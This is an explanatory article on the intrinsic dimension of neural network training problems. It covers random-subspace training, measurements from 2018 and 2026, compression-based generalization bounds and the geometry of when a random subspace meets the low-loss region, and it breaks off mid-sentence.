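# Training neural networks in small subspaces: intrinsic dimension and what the loss reveals about individual layers

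## Parameters, layers, loss and the dimension of a solution set

The intrinsic dimension of a neural network's training problem is the number of independent conditions that its weights, the adjustable numbers inside the network, have to meet before it does its task well. This number is often far smaller than the number of weights, which reaches hundreds of billions in the largest networks. It can be estimated by letting the weights move only along randomly chosen directions and finding how many directions it takes before training works. *Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes* (Li, Farkhoor and colleagues, 2018) proposed intrinsic dimension as a better gauge of a problem's difficulty than the number of weights.

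Engineers mostly follow a training run by watching a few numbers that describe the whole network. If training needs only a few directions, one might hope that a few numbers are enough to track it, even in individual layers.

### Weights, layers and the loss

The basic unit of a network is the neuron. As Petersen and Zech (2024) define it in *Mathematical theory of deep learning*, a neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the results together with one further number, the bias, and applies a fixed nonlinear function σ to the total. Neurons come in layers. In the simplest kind of network every neuron in a layer takes its inputs from the layer before, so one matrix W and one list of biases b describe the whole layer:

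output of layer ℓ = σ(W_ℓ × output of layer ℓ−1 + b_ℓ)

The parameter count, D, is the number of weights in all the layers, normally including the biases. Li and colleagues use a small network that recognises handwritten digits, with 784 inputs (one for each pixel), two layers of 200 neurons and a last layer of 10. The first layer has 784 × 200 weights and 200 biases, which makes 157,000 parameters. The second has 40,200 and the last 2,010, so D = 199,210, and nearly four fifths of the parameters are in the first layer. By comparison, the largest model in *K2-Horizon* (2026), a family of open language models from Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, has 379 billion parameters in 61 layers.

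The loss is a number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the desired ones, averaged over the training examples. Once the network's design and the data are fixed, the loss depends only on the weights, so it can be written as a function L(θ), where θ is the list of all D weights. With two weights, one could draw this function as a landscape, where the weights give the position and the loss gives the height. This is impossible with 199,210 weights, and Li and colleagues warn that intuitions from hills and valleys may be unreliable in so many dimensions.

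The gradient, ∇L(θ), is a list of D slopes, one per weight. Each slope is the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight alone went up a little. An algorithm called backpropagation computes all of them with the chain rule of calculus, working from the last layer back to the first, as *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) sets out. The slope for a weight in an early layer therefore depends on the weights in the layers after it. A training step then moves every weight a little way against its slope:

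θ_new = θ_old − η ∇L(θ_old)

The learning rate η sets the size of the step. If it is too small, training is slow, and if it is too large, the weights can overshoot the minimum or the loss can diverge (*Lectures on AI for Mathematics*, 2026). In practice, each step uses the average gradient over a small random batch of examples, because computing it over all of them would take too long. The main training stage of the largest K2-Horizon model took 450,000 steps.

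### The numbers engineers watch

A global training metric is a single number for the whole network that engineers record during training. The loss is the main one. *The Order Is The Message* (2026) lists other standard metrics: the norm of the gradient (its length, the square root of the sum of its D squared entries), the norm of the weights, and the ratio of the length of a step to the length of the weights. *K2-V2* (2025), which describes the predecessor of K2-Horizon, reports monitoring loss spikes, gradient norms and parameter norms to catch instabilities.

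During the training of the largest K2-Horizon model, every half hour an automatic monitor checked only the recent training loss. If the loss was above 0.97 for ten steps in a row and above 1.2 in at least one of them, the run went back to an earlier checkpoint, a saved copy of the weights. In one episode the loss rose to about 18, some twenty times its usual level, and it kept jumping at nearly the same place on most replays until the engineers went back about 3,500 steps. Over the whole run they rewound past the latest checkpoint 40 times. The gradient norm gave little early warning. A raised norm was associated with higher odds of a spike only in the last ten steps before it, and the K2 team suspects that this rise is already part of the spike.

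The loss makes it easy to spot a run that is diverging, but much harder to tell a healthy run from a mediocre one. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* describes training a 3-billion-parameter language model whose loss curve looked fine. After about a trillion tokens (pieces of words), however, the model scored below an older 1.7-billion-parameter model at the same point in training. The cause was that the software had split the starting weights across processors and used the same random seed for each part, so weights that should have been independent were correlated.

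*Plumbline* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which describes a system that Amazon uses to check training software, reports 61 problems across three training frameworks and five models. Of these, 32 were silent, meaning that the run carried on with a falling loss and no error. The paper explains that a falling loss shows only that the model is fitting the tokens it receives, which may be the wrong tokens. To locate a fault in the gradient, the system's developers compare the gradient with a trusted reference separately for each component of the model, such as its attention parameters, rather than using a total. These faults are software bugs, and a bug-free network whose layers learn unevenly is a different case, but measuring the parts separately may be the remedy there too.

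### More weights than the task needs

Petersen and Zech call a network "overparameterised" if it has more parameters than training examples. The classical bounds on how well a network will do on new data give no useful guarantee in this case, yet these networks often do well. For studying intrinsic dimension, a looser definition is more useful, in which a network is overparameterised if it has many more parameters than its task needs, so that many different weight settings solve the task. All the settings that reach a chosen level of performance make up the solution set. Measuring the size of this set requires the notion of a subspace.

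Suppose a network had just three weights, so that each setting was a point in ordinary space. Start at the origin and choose two directions, u and v. Moving any distance along either one, or both, reaches every point of a plane through the origin. That plane is a two-dimensional subspace. Now start from some other point θ₀ and use the same two directions. The result is a parallel plane, usually one that misses the origin, and mathematicians call it an affine subspace. Every point on it has the form

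θ = θ₀ + a·u + b·v

Two numbers, a and b, say where on the plane the network is, although all three weights may change as it moves.

Confined training uses an affine subspace because networks train well from carefully chosen random starting weights and badly from all zeros. The plane therefore has to pass through the starting point θ₀. The construction is the same with D weights and d directions, and in their experiments Li and colleagues took the directions from a fixed random matrix.

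The codimension of a set in D-dimensional space is D minus the set's dimension. In three dimensions, a plane has codimension 1 and a line has codimension 2. Codimension is also the number of independent equations that define the set. For example, x + y + z = 1 defines a plane, and adding a second independent equation reduces the plane to a line. Codimension also determines what a random slice is likely to hit. In three dimensions, a random line will almost surely miss any given line but hit any given plane. Liu and Li (2018), who also worked on the original measurement, apply this in reverse in a plain-language article of the same title: if a random line in three dimensions hits a solution, the solution set almost surely has at least two dimensions.

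### A problem with 1,000 weights

Li and colleagues introduce intrinsic dimension with a toy problem that involves no network at all. It has 1,000 weights in ten groups of 100. The first group has to sum to 1, the second to 2, and so on up to the tenth, which has to sum to 10. If S_k is the current sum of group k, the loss is

L(θ) = (S₁ − 1)² + (S₂ − 2)² + … + (S₁₀ − 10)²

In each group, 99 weights can take any value, and the hundredth must then bring the sum to its required value. The ten groups together leave 990 free choices, so the solution set is a 990-dimensional affine subspace. Starting from any solution, raising one weight and lowering another in the same group by the same amount keeps the loss at zero. The codimension of the solution set is 10, the number of sums that are constrained.

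Li and colleagues define the intrinsic dimension, d_int, as this codimension. With s for the dimension of the solution set,

D = d_int + s

and in the toy problem 1,000 = 10 + 990. Extra weights don't make the problem any harder by this measure. If each group had 110 weights, D would be 1,100, there would still be ten sums to get right, and all 100 new weights would go into s, making it 1,090. It is tempting to conclude that solutions then fill more of the space, but Li and colleagues caution that volumes are not comparable between spaces of different dimension. What does grow is the ratio s/D, which approaches 1.

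In the toy problem, the gradient for every weight in group k is 2(S_k − k), so a training step shifts all 100 weights of the group by the same amount. Suppose the first group sums to −4 at the start. The gradient for each weight is then −10, and with a learning rate of 1/200 each weight rises by 0.05, which adds 5 to the sum and brings it to 1. Ordinary gradient descent therefore moves along only ten directions, one for each group, even though all 1,000 weights are free to change.

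Li and colleagues also trained on the problem within random subspaces of the 1,000-dimensional space, and solutions first appeared when the subspace had ten dimensions. These random directions were not the ten that the gradient uses. For a real network, the claim that ordinary training stays close to some small subspace therefore needs separate evidence from the claim that a random small subspace contains a solution.

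### Counting conditions in a real network

A similar count is possible for real networks. Cooper (2018), in *The loss landscape of overparameterized neural networks*, treats each training example as one equation, which requires the network's output on that example to equal the desired output. With D parameters and m examples, where D is larger than m, Cooper proves that the parameter settings with zero loss, if any exist, form a smooth set of dimension D − m, possibly after a tiny change to the data. The proof assumes a smooth nonlinear function and one output number per example. Zero-loss settings exist, for suitable nonlinear functions, when the last layer before the output has at least m neurons. If the m equations are independent at such a setting, the loss curves upward in m directions and is flat in the rest, as measured by the Hessian, its matrix of second derivatives. A follow-up,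 *The critical locus of overparameterized neural networks* (2020), gives the dimension as D − bm when each example has b output numbers.

For two-layer networks with spare neurons, *Geometry of the Loss Landscape in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2021) describes the solution set as many affine subspaces joined into one connected set, whereas in the toy problem it is a single affine subspace.

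Cooper's theorem doesn't cover the networks people most want to understand. The digit classifier above has ten outputs and 50,000 training images, so fitting them exactly would impose 500,000 equations on 199,210 weights. The largest K2-Horizon model was trained on 15.1 trillion tokens, or about 40 for each parameter. By a strict count, neither network is overparameterised.

The idea still works because a solution does not need zero loss. Li and colleagues mostly count a weight setting as a solution if it reaches 90% of the performance of an ordinarily trained network, which is much easier than reproducing every training output exactly. No formula gives the number of conditions this requirement imposes, so researchers have to measure it.

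"Intrinsic dimension" also has an older meaning, which applies to a dataset or to a layer's activations (the numbers its neurons put out). *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (2025) defines it as the fewest dimensions that can represent the points accurately. Three common estimators all work from the distances between neighbouring points (*Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, 2026). *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) applied such estimators to six language models and found that the value peaks in the middle layers. This older quantity describes the data as it passes through the network and has a value for each layer, whereas the d_int of Li and colleagues describes the weights and the task and has one value for the whole network.

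### Two questions

Solving the toy problem requires searching only ten directions out of 1,000. Small networks can behave in much the same way. *Visualizing the loss landscapes of physics-informed neural networks* (2026) reports that a network with 480 parameters, trained to solve a physics problem, reached the same final loss in a random ten-dimensional affine subspace as in the full parameter space, though it took longer. It is less clear whether something similar holds for networks with millions or billions of weights, and for hard tasks.

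A single number for the whole network may not show what an individual layer is doing. In the toy problem, if the ten groups stand for layers, a loss of 4 may mean that one group is off by 2 or that four groups are off by 1 each. The loss can also fall from 9 to 4 while one group gets worse, if a group that was off by 3 becomes correct and another that was correct becomes off by 2. The gradient norm is ambiguous in the same way, since two layers with gradient norms of 3 and 4 give a total of 5, and so do two layers with norms of 5 and 0. Individual layers are even harder to assess in real networks, because each layer works on the output of the one before and no term of the loss belongs to any single layer.

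Measurements of a whole network can hide what individual layers do. In *A Unified Noise-Curvature View of Loss of Trainability* (2025), a stability signal for the full network mostly followed the first layer and hid that deeper layers were stable. In *LCA* (2019), Lan, Liu and colleagues divided the change in the loss among the layers of an image classifier and found that the first and last layers increased the loss over the course of training, even though the total loss fell.

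## Experiments that train networks in random subspaces

Li and colleagues estimated the intrinsic dimension of a real network by training it in larger and larger random subspaces and noting the size at which it first did nearly as well as an ordinarily trained network. Most later measurements use this procedure or a version with one part changed.

### The procedure

During confined training the weights always have the form

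θ = θ₀ + P z

where θ₀ is the list of D random starting weights, P is a matrix of random numbers with D rows and d columns, and z is a list of d trainable numbers. θ₀ and P stay frozen and only z changes. One measurement goes as follows:

1. Choose d, draw θ₀ and P at random, and scale each column of P to length 1, so that a step of one unit in z moves the weights by about one unit.
2. Set all d entries of z to zero. The network then starts exactly at θ₀.
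3. For each batch of examples, compute the gradient for all D weights by backpropagation and multiply it by the transpose of P. This gives d slopes, one for each entry of z.
4. Move z a little way against these slopes, recompute the weights, and go on to the next batch.
5. At the end of training, record the network's performance. Then repeat everything with a larger d, until performance reaches a threshold.

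Each column of P is one random direction, and moving along it changes weights in every layer. Step 3 keeps only the part of the gradient that lies inside the subspace, and this part is usually tiny. With 750 random directions and the digit classifier's 199,210 weights, it averages 0.4% of the gradient's squared length.

When d equals D, the procedure is equivalent to ordinary training with rotated axes. The rotation does not affect the steps that plain gradient descent takes, but it does affect those of Adam, a popular optimiser that adjusts the step size separately for each coordinate. When Adam is used, restricting training to a random subspace therefore changes more than the number of available directions.

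A successful run proves that the subspace contains a solution. After a failed run, the subspace may be too small to contain one, or the optimiser may have missed one that is there. Even a subspace large enough to meet a flat solution set, like the one in the toy problem, may miss a set of another shape. *Predicting When Random Low-Dimensional Reparameterizations Train Neural Networks* (Cheng, Eslamian and colleagues, 2026) separates the question of whether a random slice meets the low-loss region from the question of how well gradient-based training can get there on a realistic budget. Geometric theory can predict whether the slice meets the region, but the measured dimension also depends on how well training works.

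The main practical obstacle is the size of the matrix P, which has 149 million entries for the digit classifier at d = 750. With a full matrix, Li and colleagues could not go above d = 1,000 for a network of 62,006 weights that classifies colour photographs, and that task needed more dimensions. They switched to a sparse matrix, in which about one entry in √D is nonzero, and for the largest networks to the Fastfood transform, which computes the product Pz from a few simple random matrices without storing P.

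### Why the threshold is 90%

Li and colleagues tried counting a subspace run as a "100%" solution if its performance was statistically indistinguishable from that of ordinary training, the baseline. The dimension measured this way varied widely. It could be nearly as high as D when the baseline was a very well-tuned network. In other cases, confining training to the subspace worked as a regulariser, meaning a restriction that keeps a network from fitting the noise in its training data. This raised performance very slightly, and the dimension dropped sharply.

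"Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes" uses the smallest subspace dimension d that reaches 90% of the baseline's performance, a threshold chosen after looking at a number of plots of performance against d. With a threshold very close to the baseline, the tiny changes in accuracy that training noise always causes would change the measured d a lot. The measurement is steadier at 90%. The baseline is generally the best directly trained network. Performance means accuracy on held-out images for classification tasks and total reward for control tasks, rather than loss, because the scale of the loss differs from model to model.

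The number of dimensions a network needs depends on the accuracy threshold, though Li and colleagues expected most of their conclusions to hold under a different one. They trained LeNet, an early convolutional network, which slides small filters across an image, on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. LeNet needed about 1,000 dimensions to classify 45% of the images correctly and 2,900 to reach about 52%, which is 90% of its ordinary accuracy of about 58%. A ResNet, a deeper and more accurate convolutional network, reached LeNet's 90% threshold with between 1,000 and 2,000 dimensions, but it needed 20,000 to 50,000 to reach 90% of its own ordinary accuracy, which was much higher.

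### Dimensions measured in 2018

The table gives the main measurements by Li and colleagues. MNIST is a set of handwritten digits, and ImageNet is a much larger collection of photographs. The last three tasks are control problems: keeping a pole upright, making a simulated humanoid walk, and playing the video game Pong from screen pixels.

| Task | Network | Parameters (D) | 90% intrinsic dimension | Share of D |
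|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Fully connected | 199,210 | 750 | 0.4% |
| MNIST | LeNet | 44,426 | 290 | 0.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | Fully connected | 656,810 | 9,000 | 1.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | LeNet | 62,006 | 2,900 | 4.7% |
| ImageNet | SqueezeNet | 1,248,424 | over 500,000 | over 40% |
| Inverted pendulum | Fully connected | 562 | 4 | 0.7% |
| Walking humanoid | Fully connected | 166,673 | 700 | 0.4% |
| Pong | Convolutional | 1,005,974 | 6,000 | 0.6% |

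The figures for easy tasks are surprisingly low. Four numbers are enough to balance the pendulum perfectly, and the humanoid task is about as hard, by this measure, as reading digits with a fully connected network. The ImageNet figure is only a lower bound. SqueezeNet, a compact image classifier, reached 55.5% accuracy in ordinary training, so it had to pass about 50% in a subspace. With 500,000 dimensions it reached 34.3%. Each run took six or seven days on four GPUs, and the team ran out of time before finding a subspace large enough. The experiments therefore gave no evidence that a small subspace is enough for ImageNet, the hardest task in the set.

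The 750 figure is based on a low accuracy threshold. Ordinary networks classify about 99% of the digits correctly, and the confined network is allowed more than ten times as many mistakes. To test whether a tiny ordinary network with 750 weights might do just as well, Li and colleagues trained 1,000 small fully connected networks of random shapes. At most levels of performance, the smallest one that matched a subspace run still had more trainable parameters than that run. The gap was narrower for convolutional networks, where the best-designed small ones came close to the subspace results. The low figure for fully connected networks therefore partly reflects how inefficiently they use their parameters.

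#### Twenty networks of different sizes

In the best-known result, Li and colleagues measured the dimension on MNIST for 20 fully connected networks, with one to five hidden layers of 50, 100, 200 or 400 neurons each. The largest network had 24.1 times as many parameters as the smallest, but the 90% dimension varied by a factor of only 1.33, and the researchers thought much of that variation might be noise. Since D = d_int + s, nearly every extra weight must have increased s, the dimension of the solution set. This may explain why large networks are easier to train. Li and colleagues claimed only that the dimension stays near 750 across a wide range of network shapes, not that it does so for all fully connected networks.

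These figures use a shared target of 90% accuracy for all 20 networks. When each network had to reach 90% of its own ordinary performance, the factor rose slightly, to 1.42. The choice of target mattered much more on CIFAR-10, where D varied 12-fold. The intrinsic dimension varied 5.0-fold when each network's target was relative to its own baseline, but only 1.52-fold when all of them had to reach 50% accuracy. Bigger networks performed better, so their relative targets were harder to reach.

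#### Changing the data

If the dimension reflects the task, then spoiling the data should change it. Li and colleagues scrambled the pixels of the MNIST images, applying the same random rearrangement to every image. A fully connected network has no notion of which pixels are neighbours, and its dimension stayed at 750. LeNet relies on neighbouring pixels, and its dimension rose from 290 to 1,400, above that of the fully connected network. (A summary table in the supplement gives 650 for the same case, without explanation. Either figure is more than double the original.)

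They also tested variants of LeNet to see which of its features kept the dimension low. A variant with different filters at each position, so that positions no longer shared weights, needed 600 dimensions on MNIST. Another kept the shared weights but used filters that covered the whole image, and needed 425. A network with neither shared weights nor local filters needed 2,000. Each feature lowered the dimension, and LeNet, which has both, needed the fewest.

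The most drastic change was to assign the labels at random, so that the network could only memorise them. Accuracy was then measured on the training images, because random labels on new images can't be predicted. A fully connected network with 959,610 parameters, which needed about 750 dimensions for the real labels, now needed 190,000, or 3.8 trainable numbers for each of the 50,000 labels. It needed 130,000 with half the labelled images and 90,000 with a tenth of them, which is 18 per label. The number per label falls as the set grows, for reasons that are unclear. Li and colleagues suggest that the network may build a shared mechanism for memorising labels, but they did not test this.

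The experiment with random labels is the strongest evidence that intrinsic dimension depends on the task as well as the network. Randomizing the labels raised the dimension about 250-fold, even though the network architecture and the images stayed the same.

### A seed and 750 numbers

A network trained in a subspace takes very little space to store. A computer generates random numbers from a seed, a single starting number, and the same seed always gives the same sequence. The digit classifier can therefore be sent as two seeds, one for θ₀ and one for P, and the 750 entries of z. This shrinks the file from about 800 kilobytes to about 3, a factor of roughly 260. The recipient still has to rebuild all 199,210 weights before using the network, so it runs no faster.

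This connects the dimension to the minimum description length principle, under which the best model of some data is the one with the shortest combined description of the model and of the data given the model. Li and colleagues treat d as an upper bound on the description length of a solution and say they do not know how tight the bound is.

*The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* (Blier and Ollivier, 2018) uses this result to estimate how far a network can compress the MNIST labels. Sending the 60,000 labels directly to someone who already has the images takes log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits per label, or 199,000 bits in total. LeNet's 290 numbers, at 32 bits each, take 9,280 bits, about a twentieth of that. But the network misclassifies about a tenth of the digits, so the sender must also transmit corrections. Their length could be calculated from the training loss, but the paper that gave the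 290 figure did not report it, so 9,280 bits is only a lower bound on the full message.

Blier and Ollivier found a shorter code that never sends any weights. The sender transmits the labels in blocks and encodes each block using a network trained on the blocks already sent, which the recipient can train too. The complete message came to 4,100 bits, with a network that reached 99.5% accuracy. The intrinsic dimension at 32 bits per number is thus a loose measure of how much information a solution needs. This is clearer still with random labels, where the subspace network uses 3.8 numbers of 32 bits each, or about 120 bits, to memorise a label that carries 3.3 bits.

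Much of the slack comes from using 32 bits for each entry of z. In *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization*, Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2022) trained networks in random subspaces and then quantised z. They rounded its entries to a small set of values, which they tuned during training, and gave the common values shorter codes. Their most compact useful LeNet for MNIST took 0.38 kilobytes, about 3,000 bits.

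Such compression gives a guarantee about new data. If a description of b bits is enough to specify a network, then with probability at least 1 − δ its true error rate R obeys

R ≤ R_train + √((b ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

where R_train is the error on the n training examples. The idea is that few networks have such short descriptions, so it would be a remarkable coincidence if one of them fitted the training set well by luck. For 60,000 images and δ = 0.05, LeNet's 9,280 bits allow a gap of about 23 percentage points between training error and true error, and 3,000 bits allow about 13. With a tighter version of the formula, Lotfi and colleagues could guarantee an error of at most 11.6% on MNIST. On CIFAR-10 the guarantee was only 58.2%, far worse than the error such networks actually make. When they shuffled the CIFAR-10 labels, no subspace dimension gave any guarantee, because a subspace large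 enough to fit the labels took more bits to describe than the labels themselves. *From Low Intrinsic Dimensionality to Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds in Deep Multi-Task Learning* (2025) extends this use of small subspaces to networks that learn several tasks.

### Redrawing the directions at every step

Compression depends on a single frozen P, but if the aim is to train well with few directions, the directions can change during training. In *Improving Neural Network Training in Low Dimensional Random Bases*, Gressmann, Eaton-Rosen and Luschi (2020) drew d new random directions at every training step, measured the slope of the loss along each one from the current weights, and took a step. They compared this with the frozen subspace at d = 250, about 1/400 of the number of weights in the networks. The table shows accuracy on held-out images after 100 passes through the data.

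| Task and network | Frozen directions | Redrawn directions | Ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 80.0% | 93.9% | 98.3% |
| MNIST, convolutional | 88.9% | 97.2% | 99.4% |
| CIFAR-10, fully connected | 21.4% | 43.8% | 52.1% |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 37.2% | 54.6% | 81.4% |

In the frozen column, a different team checks the 2018 work on different networks. At 250 dimensions, their convolutional network reached 89% of its ordinary accuracy on MNIST, just short of the threshold, which fits the 2018 figure of 290 for LeNet. Their fully connected network reached 81%, as expected if it needed several hundred more dimensions.

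Redrawing the random directions at every step closes much of the gap, but 250 is then the number of directions per step, not the dimension of the subspace. The fully connected MNIST network has 101,770 weights, so after about 400 steps training has used more directions than there are weights and is no longer confined to a small subspace. Cheng and colleagues make the same distinction and keep their random map fixed, because they want to know whether one particular subspace contains a solution. The results with redrawn directions are therefore weak evidence about intrinsic dimension, but they show how much of the gradient a training step can discard.

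A network can learn from a few random directions redrawn at each step, but it ends up less accurate than with ordinary training. On the CIFAR-10 convolutional network, Gressmann and colleagues needed 10,000 directions per step, almost a tenth of the number of weights, to reach 90% of ordinary accuracy. With only two directions per step, the network reached 48.2% after 2.5 million steps, against 68.1% for ordinary training over the same number of passes through the data. By then it had drawn five million directions for 122,570 weights, so the shortfall can't come from a lack of reachable weight settings. In another experiment, they trained normally for a while and then switched to redrawn directions without retuning the step size. If the network was already above the accuracy that redrawn directions reach by themselves, it fell back to that level, which suggests that the steps were too noisy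 to keep it at the better weights.

Gressmann and colleagues also gave separate random directions to separate parts of the network. A random direction in a very large space is usually nearly at right angles to the gradient, so a few of them approximate it poorly. Splitting the weights into smaller groups makes each approximation easier. In a five-layer convolutional network, they compared 1,250 directions for the whole network with 250 for each layer, redrawing them in both cases. The layered version was more accurate by 0.6 percentage points on MNIST, 1.0 on Fashion-MNIST (a similar dataset of clothing images) and 3.9 on CIFAR-10. Separate groups also helped when the directions were frozen, but not enough to match redrawing them.

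A small ResNet with 78,330 weights was harder to train in a random subspace. Training used 7,982 parameters, about a tenth of the number of weights, divided among the layers in proportion to their size. The network reached 70.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with redrawn directions and 58.4% with frozen ones, compared with 83.8% for ordinary training. The frozen subspace thus gave only about 70% of ordinary accuracy, so this network's intrinsic dimension must be a much larger share of D than the digit classifier's 0.4%.

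### Measurements from 2026

Two sets of measurements from 2026 go beyond image classification and games, and at first sight they point in opposite directions.

Shoaib and Li (2026), in *Measuring trainable degrees of freedom in materials graph neural networks*, studied networks that predict the properties of materials (Kangming Li was not on the 2018 team). A graph neural network treats a material as atoms joined by links and passes information along those links. Shoaib and Li cut three designs, CGCNN, ALIGNN and DimeNet++, down to one layer with about 85,000 parameters each and trained them in frozen random subspaces on six tasks. They recorded the smallest dimension at which performance was within 10% of a run with d = D.

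The share of parameters needed varied a lot by task and by network design. All three networks needed about 5% of their parameters to tell metals from non-metals and about 10% to predict stiffness (the bulk modulus). For the energy released when a material forms, ALIGNN needed 15% and the other two needed half or more. For the band gap, an electronic property, ALIGNN needed 10% and the others about half. Restricting the subspace hurt performance most on vibration frequencies, but the results there and for the refractive index varied so much from run to run that a precise threshold means little.

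More data sometimes raised the threshold. With a tenth of the band-gap data, DimeNet++ needed at most 5% of its dimensions to match its full-space result. It needed about 20% with a quarter of the data and 40 to 50% with all of it. For formation energy and stiffness, the amount of data made little consistent difference.

Widening the networks on the stiffness task gave the result that differs most from the 2018 findings. As ALIGNN grew from 86,000 to 1.06 million parameters, the threshold stayed at a similar fraction of D, so the number of dimensions rose about twelvefold. In the 2018 MNIST sweep, the same kind of growth left the dimension almost unchanged. DimeNet++ also kept a similar fraction, between 5% and 8%, but its parameter count grew only from 84,000 to 192,000.

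The physics problems needed far fewer dimensions. The 480-parameter network described earlier matched its ordinary final loss in a ten-dimensional subspace (2% of D). *Visualizing the loss landscapes of physics-informed neural networks* repeats the test on a harder problem, the twisting of a rubber-like disc, where a 775-parameter network roughly matched its ordinary final loss in 50 dimensions (6%). Each problem was tested with two different loss functions, and the figures were the same for both.

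Before concluding that the studies conflict, one has to look at what each of them asked the confined network to achieve.

The 2018 team and Shoaib and Li both allow a 10% loss, but for most tasks the materials study applies this to error instead of accuracy, which is stricter. ALIGNN's average error on formation energy was 0.048, and always predicting the average would give 1.059. A confined run passes only if its error is below 0.053, so it has to recover 99.5% of the improvement over always predicting the average. On MNIST, a run passes with about 89% of the improvement over random guessing. The materials threshold is therefore closer to the "100%" dimension, which the 2018 team found to be unstable and sometimes nearly as large as D. The metals task is the exception because it uses a classification score, which is 0.5 for guessing and 0.949 for the full ALIGNN model. Reaching 90% of the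 full model's score takes only 79% of the improvement, and this task has the lowest threshold. Shoaib and Li say that the two kinds of threshold are not equivalent. A strict tolerance doesn't explain everything, however, because the stiffness task requires 97% of the improvement, nearly as much as formation energy, and all three designs managed it with about 10% of D.

The baselines also differ. Shoaib and Li compare each run with a d = D run of the same network that also goes through the random projection. This isolates the effect of having fewer directions, whereas the 2018 comparison with the best ordinary network also includes any effect of the projection itself. It also gives each network in the width experiment its own target. In the 2018 CIFAR-10 sweep, the rise was 5.0-fold with separate baselines but 1.52-fold with a shared one. Shoaib and Li acknowledge that differences in the error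 each width can attain may contribute to the growth. A sweep in which every width had to reach the same error would show how much.

The materials networks are also small for their task. Each had about 85,000 parameters and, for formation energy, some 124,000 training materials. A network with few spare weights can't have a large solution set. But the result depends on how hard the task is for a network of a given size, not on size alone. LeNet has 44,426 parameters, yet on MNIST it needed a subspace with only 0.7% as many dimensions, and the physics networks were a hundred times smaller than the materials ones. The smaller physics network had to reproduce a single smooth curve, and ten trainable numbers may well be enough for that. Its result is also less precise than it looks, because the experiment tried only five subspace sizes, with one random projection for each, and compared final losses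 without a fixed percentage threshold.

The 2026 results do not overturn the 2018 measurements, but they show that extra parameters do not always leave the dimension unchanged. Shoaib and Li tested width at three sizes on one task, and they describe the result as a breakdown of that invariance under their protocol, not as a new scaling law.

### What else moves the number

The measured dimension also depends on the training method. On MNIST, Li and colleagues generally measured higher dimensions with Adam than with plain gradient descent, because the ordinary networks trained with Adam performed better and so set a higher threshold. In control problems, a pole-balancing task in a simple simulator needed 25 dimensions with a method that learns the value of each possible move. The inverted pendulum, essentially the same task in a more realistic simulator, needed 4 with a method that tries random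 changes to the weights. The task, network and threshold also differed, so the training method may be only part of the reason.

The random matrix matters less, as long as it is frozen and well spread out. Li and colleagues repeated the MNIST runs with different random matrices and found that the draw made little difference. When Lotfi and colleagues moved a pretrained image classifier to a new task, dense, sparse and much faster structured matrices performed almost identically. A matrix that moved only a few influential parameters, mainly those that rescale each layer's activations, did better than random directions on that task, but it soon stopped improving when they trained from scratch. Shoaib and Li tried four ways of building the matrix on one materials task, and all four passed the threshold by the time the subspace dimension reached 10% of D. The distribution of the random numbers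 made a bigger difference when Gressmann and colleagues redrew the directions at each step. On the CIFAR-10 convolutional network, normally distributed entries gave 52.3% accuracy, uniformly distributed ones 41.0%, and entries with only two possible values 28.5%.

Cheng and colleagues ran such experiments on both image and language models. They also found that the change from failure to success as d grows is sharp but depends on the training protocol. Intrinsic dimensions are therefore comparable only if the threshold, baseline, optimiser and training time are similar.

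Even a carefully measured dimension shows only that a subspace of that size is enough. Ordinary training does not use P and has no reason to stay in the subspace that P defines. Ordinary training and subspace training can also behave quite differently. With plain gradient descent at one fixed learning rate, Li and colleagues could not train fully connected networks with more than five hidden layers in the ordinary way, but they could reliably train the same networks in random subspaces with up to ten layers. The subspace used in a successful run is also arbitrary, and another random subspace of the same size would work about as well.

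Ordinary training may still favour a small set of directions, which researchers can look for by building subspaces from the recorded path of the weights. Earlier experiments showed that networks can be trained in random subspaces. *Emergent Low-Rank Training Dynamics in MLPs with Smooth Activations* (2026) argues that in fully connected networks, ordinary gradient descent by itself concentrates its updates in particular low-dimensional subspaces, which depend on the starting weights and on the first layer's gradient at the start of training.

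## Theory of when a random subspace contains a solution

Counting constraints is enough when the solution set is flat, as in the toy problem. In a real network, the region of low loss is curved and limited in size, so a small subspace could miss it. *How many degrees of freedom do we need to train deep networks* (Larsen, Fort and colleagues, 2021) gives a condition that also covers such regions and depends on where training starts.

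### A jump from failure to success

For a target loss ε, the solution set is the sublevel set, which consists of all weight settings with a loss of at most ε. For a chosen dimension d, the team trained with Adam in a random d-dimensional subspace and recorded whether the loss reached ε. They repeated this with new starting weights and new directions. The share of successful runs estimates the probability that a random d-dimensional subspace contains a solution.

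They did this for two small convolutional networks and a ResNet with about 272,000 weights, on image datasets such as MNIST and CIFAR-10. As d grew, the success probability jumped from 0 to 1 over a narrow range. They call the smallest d with a success probability of at least 90% the threshold training dimension. For the smallest network, they estimated this probability from ten runs per setting. For the ResNet, they used only three runs per setting and required two to succeed, so its threshold is much rougher.

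A lower target loss raised the threshold, and a lower starting loss reduced it. The threshold therefore depends on both the target and the starting point, whereas the 90% intrinsic dimension uses a single target and random starting weights.

### Gaussian width and Gordon's theorem

A random subspace is more likely to hit a region that looks larger from the starting point. Larsen and colleagues compare this to looking at the night sky in a random direction, where you would be more likely to see the moon if it were closer.

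The region's shadow is what we get by sliding each point of the region along its ray from the starting point until it lies on the sphere of radius 1 around the starting point. A subspace through the starting point is made up of whole lines through that point, so it hits the region exactly when it hits the shadow.

Gaussian width measures the size of the shadow. Take a list g of D independent, normally distributed random numbers and treat it as a direction. Measure how far the set S extends in that direction, multiply by the length of g, and halve the result. The average over all g is the width:

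w(S) = ½ × average over g of the largest value of g · (x − y), for x and y in S

An m-dimensional ball of radius r has Gaussian width w of about r√m. When r = 1, w² is about m, so w² behaves like a dimension.

Gordon's escape theorem, from 1988, supplies one half of the condition: a random d-dimensional subspace almost certainly misses the region if d + w² is clearly below D. Later work proved the other half for convex sets, which contain the whole line between any two of their points. For these, the subspace almost certainly hits if d + w² is clearly above D. The threshold is therefore

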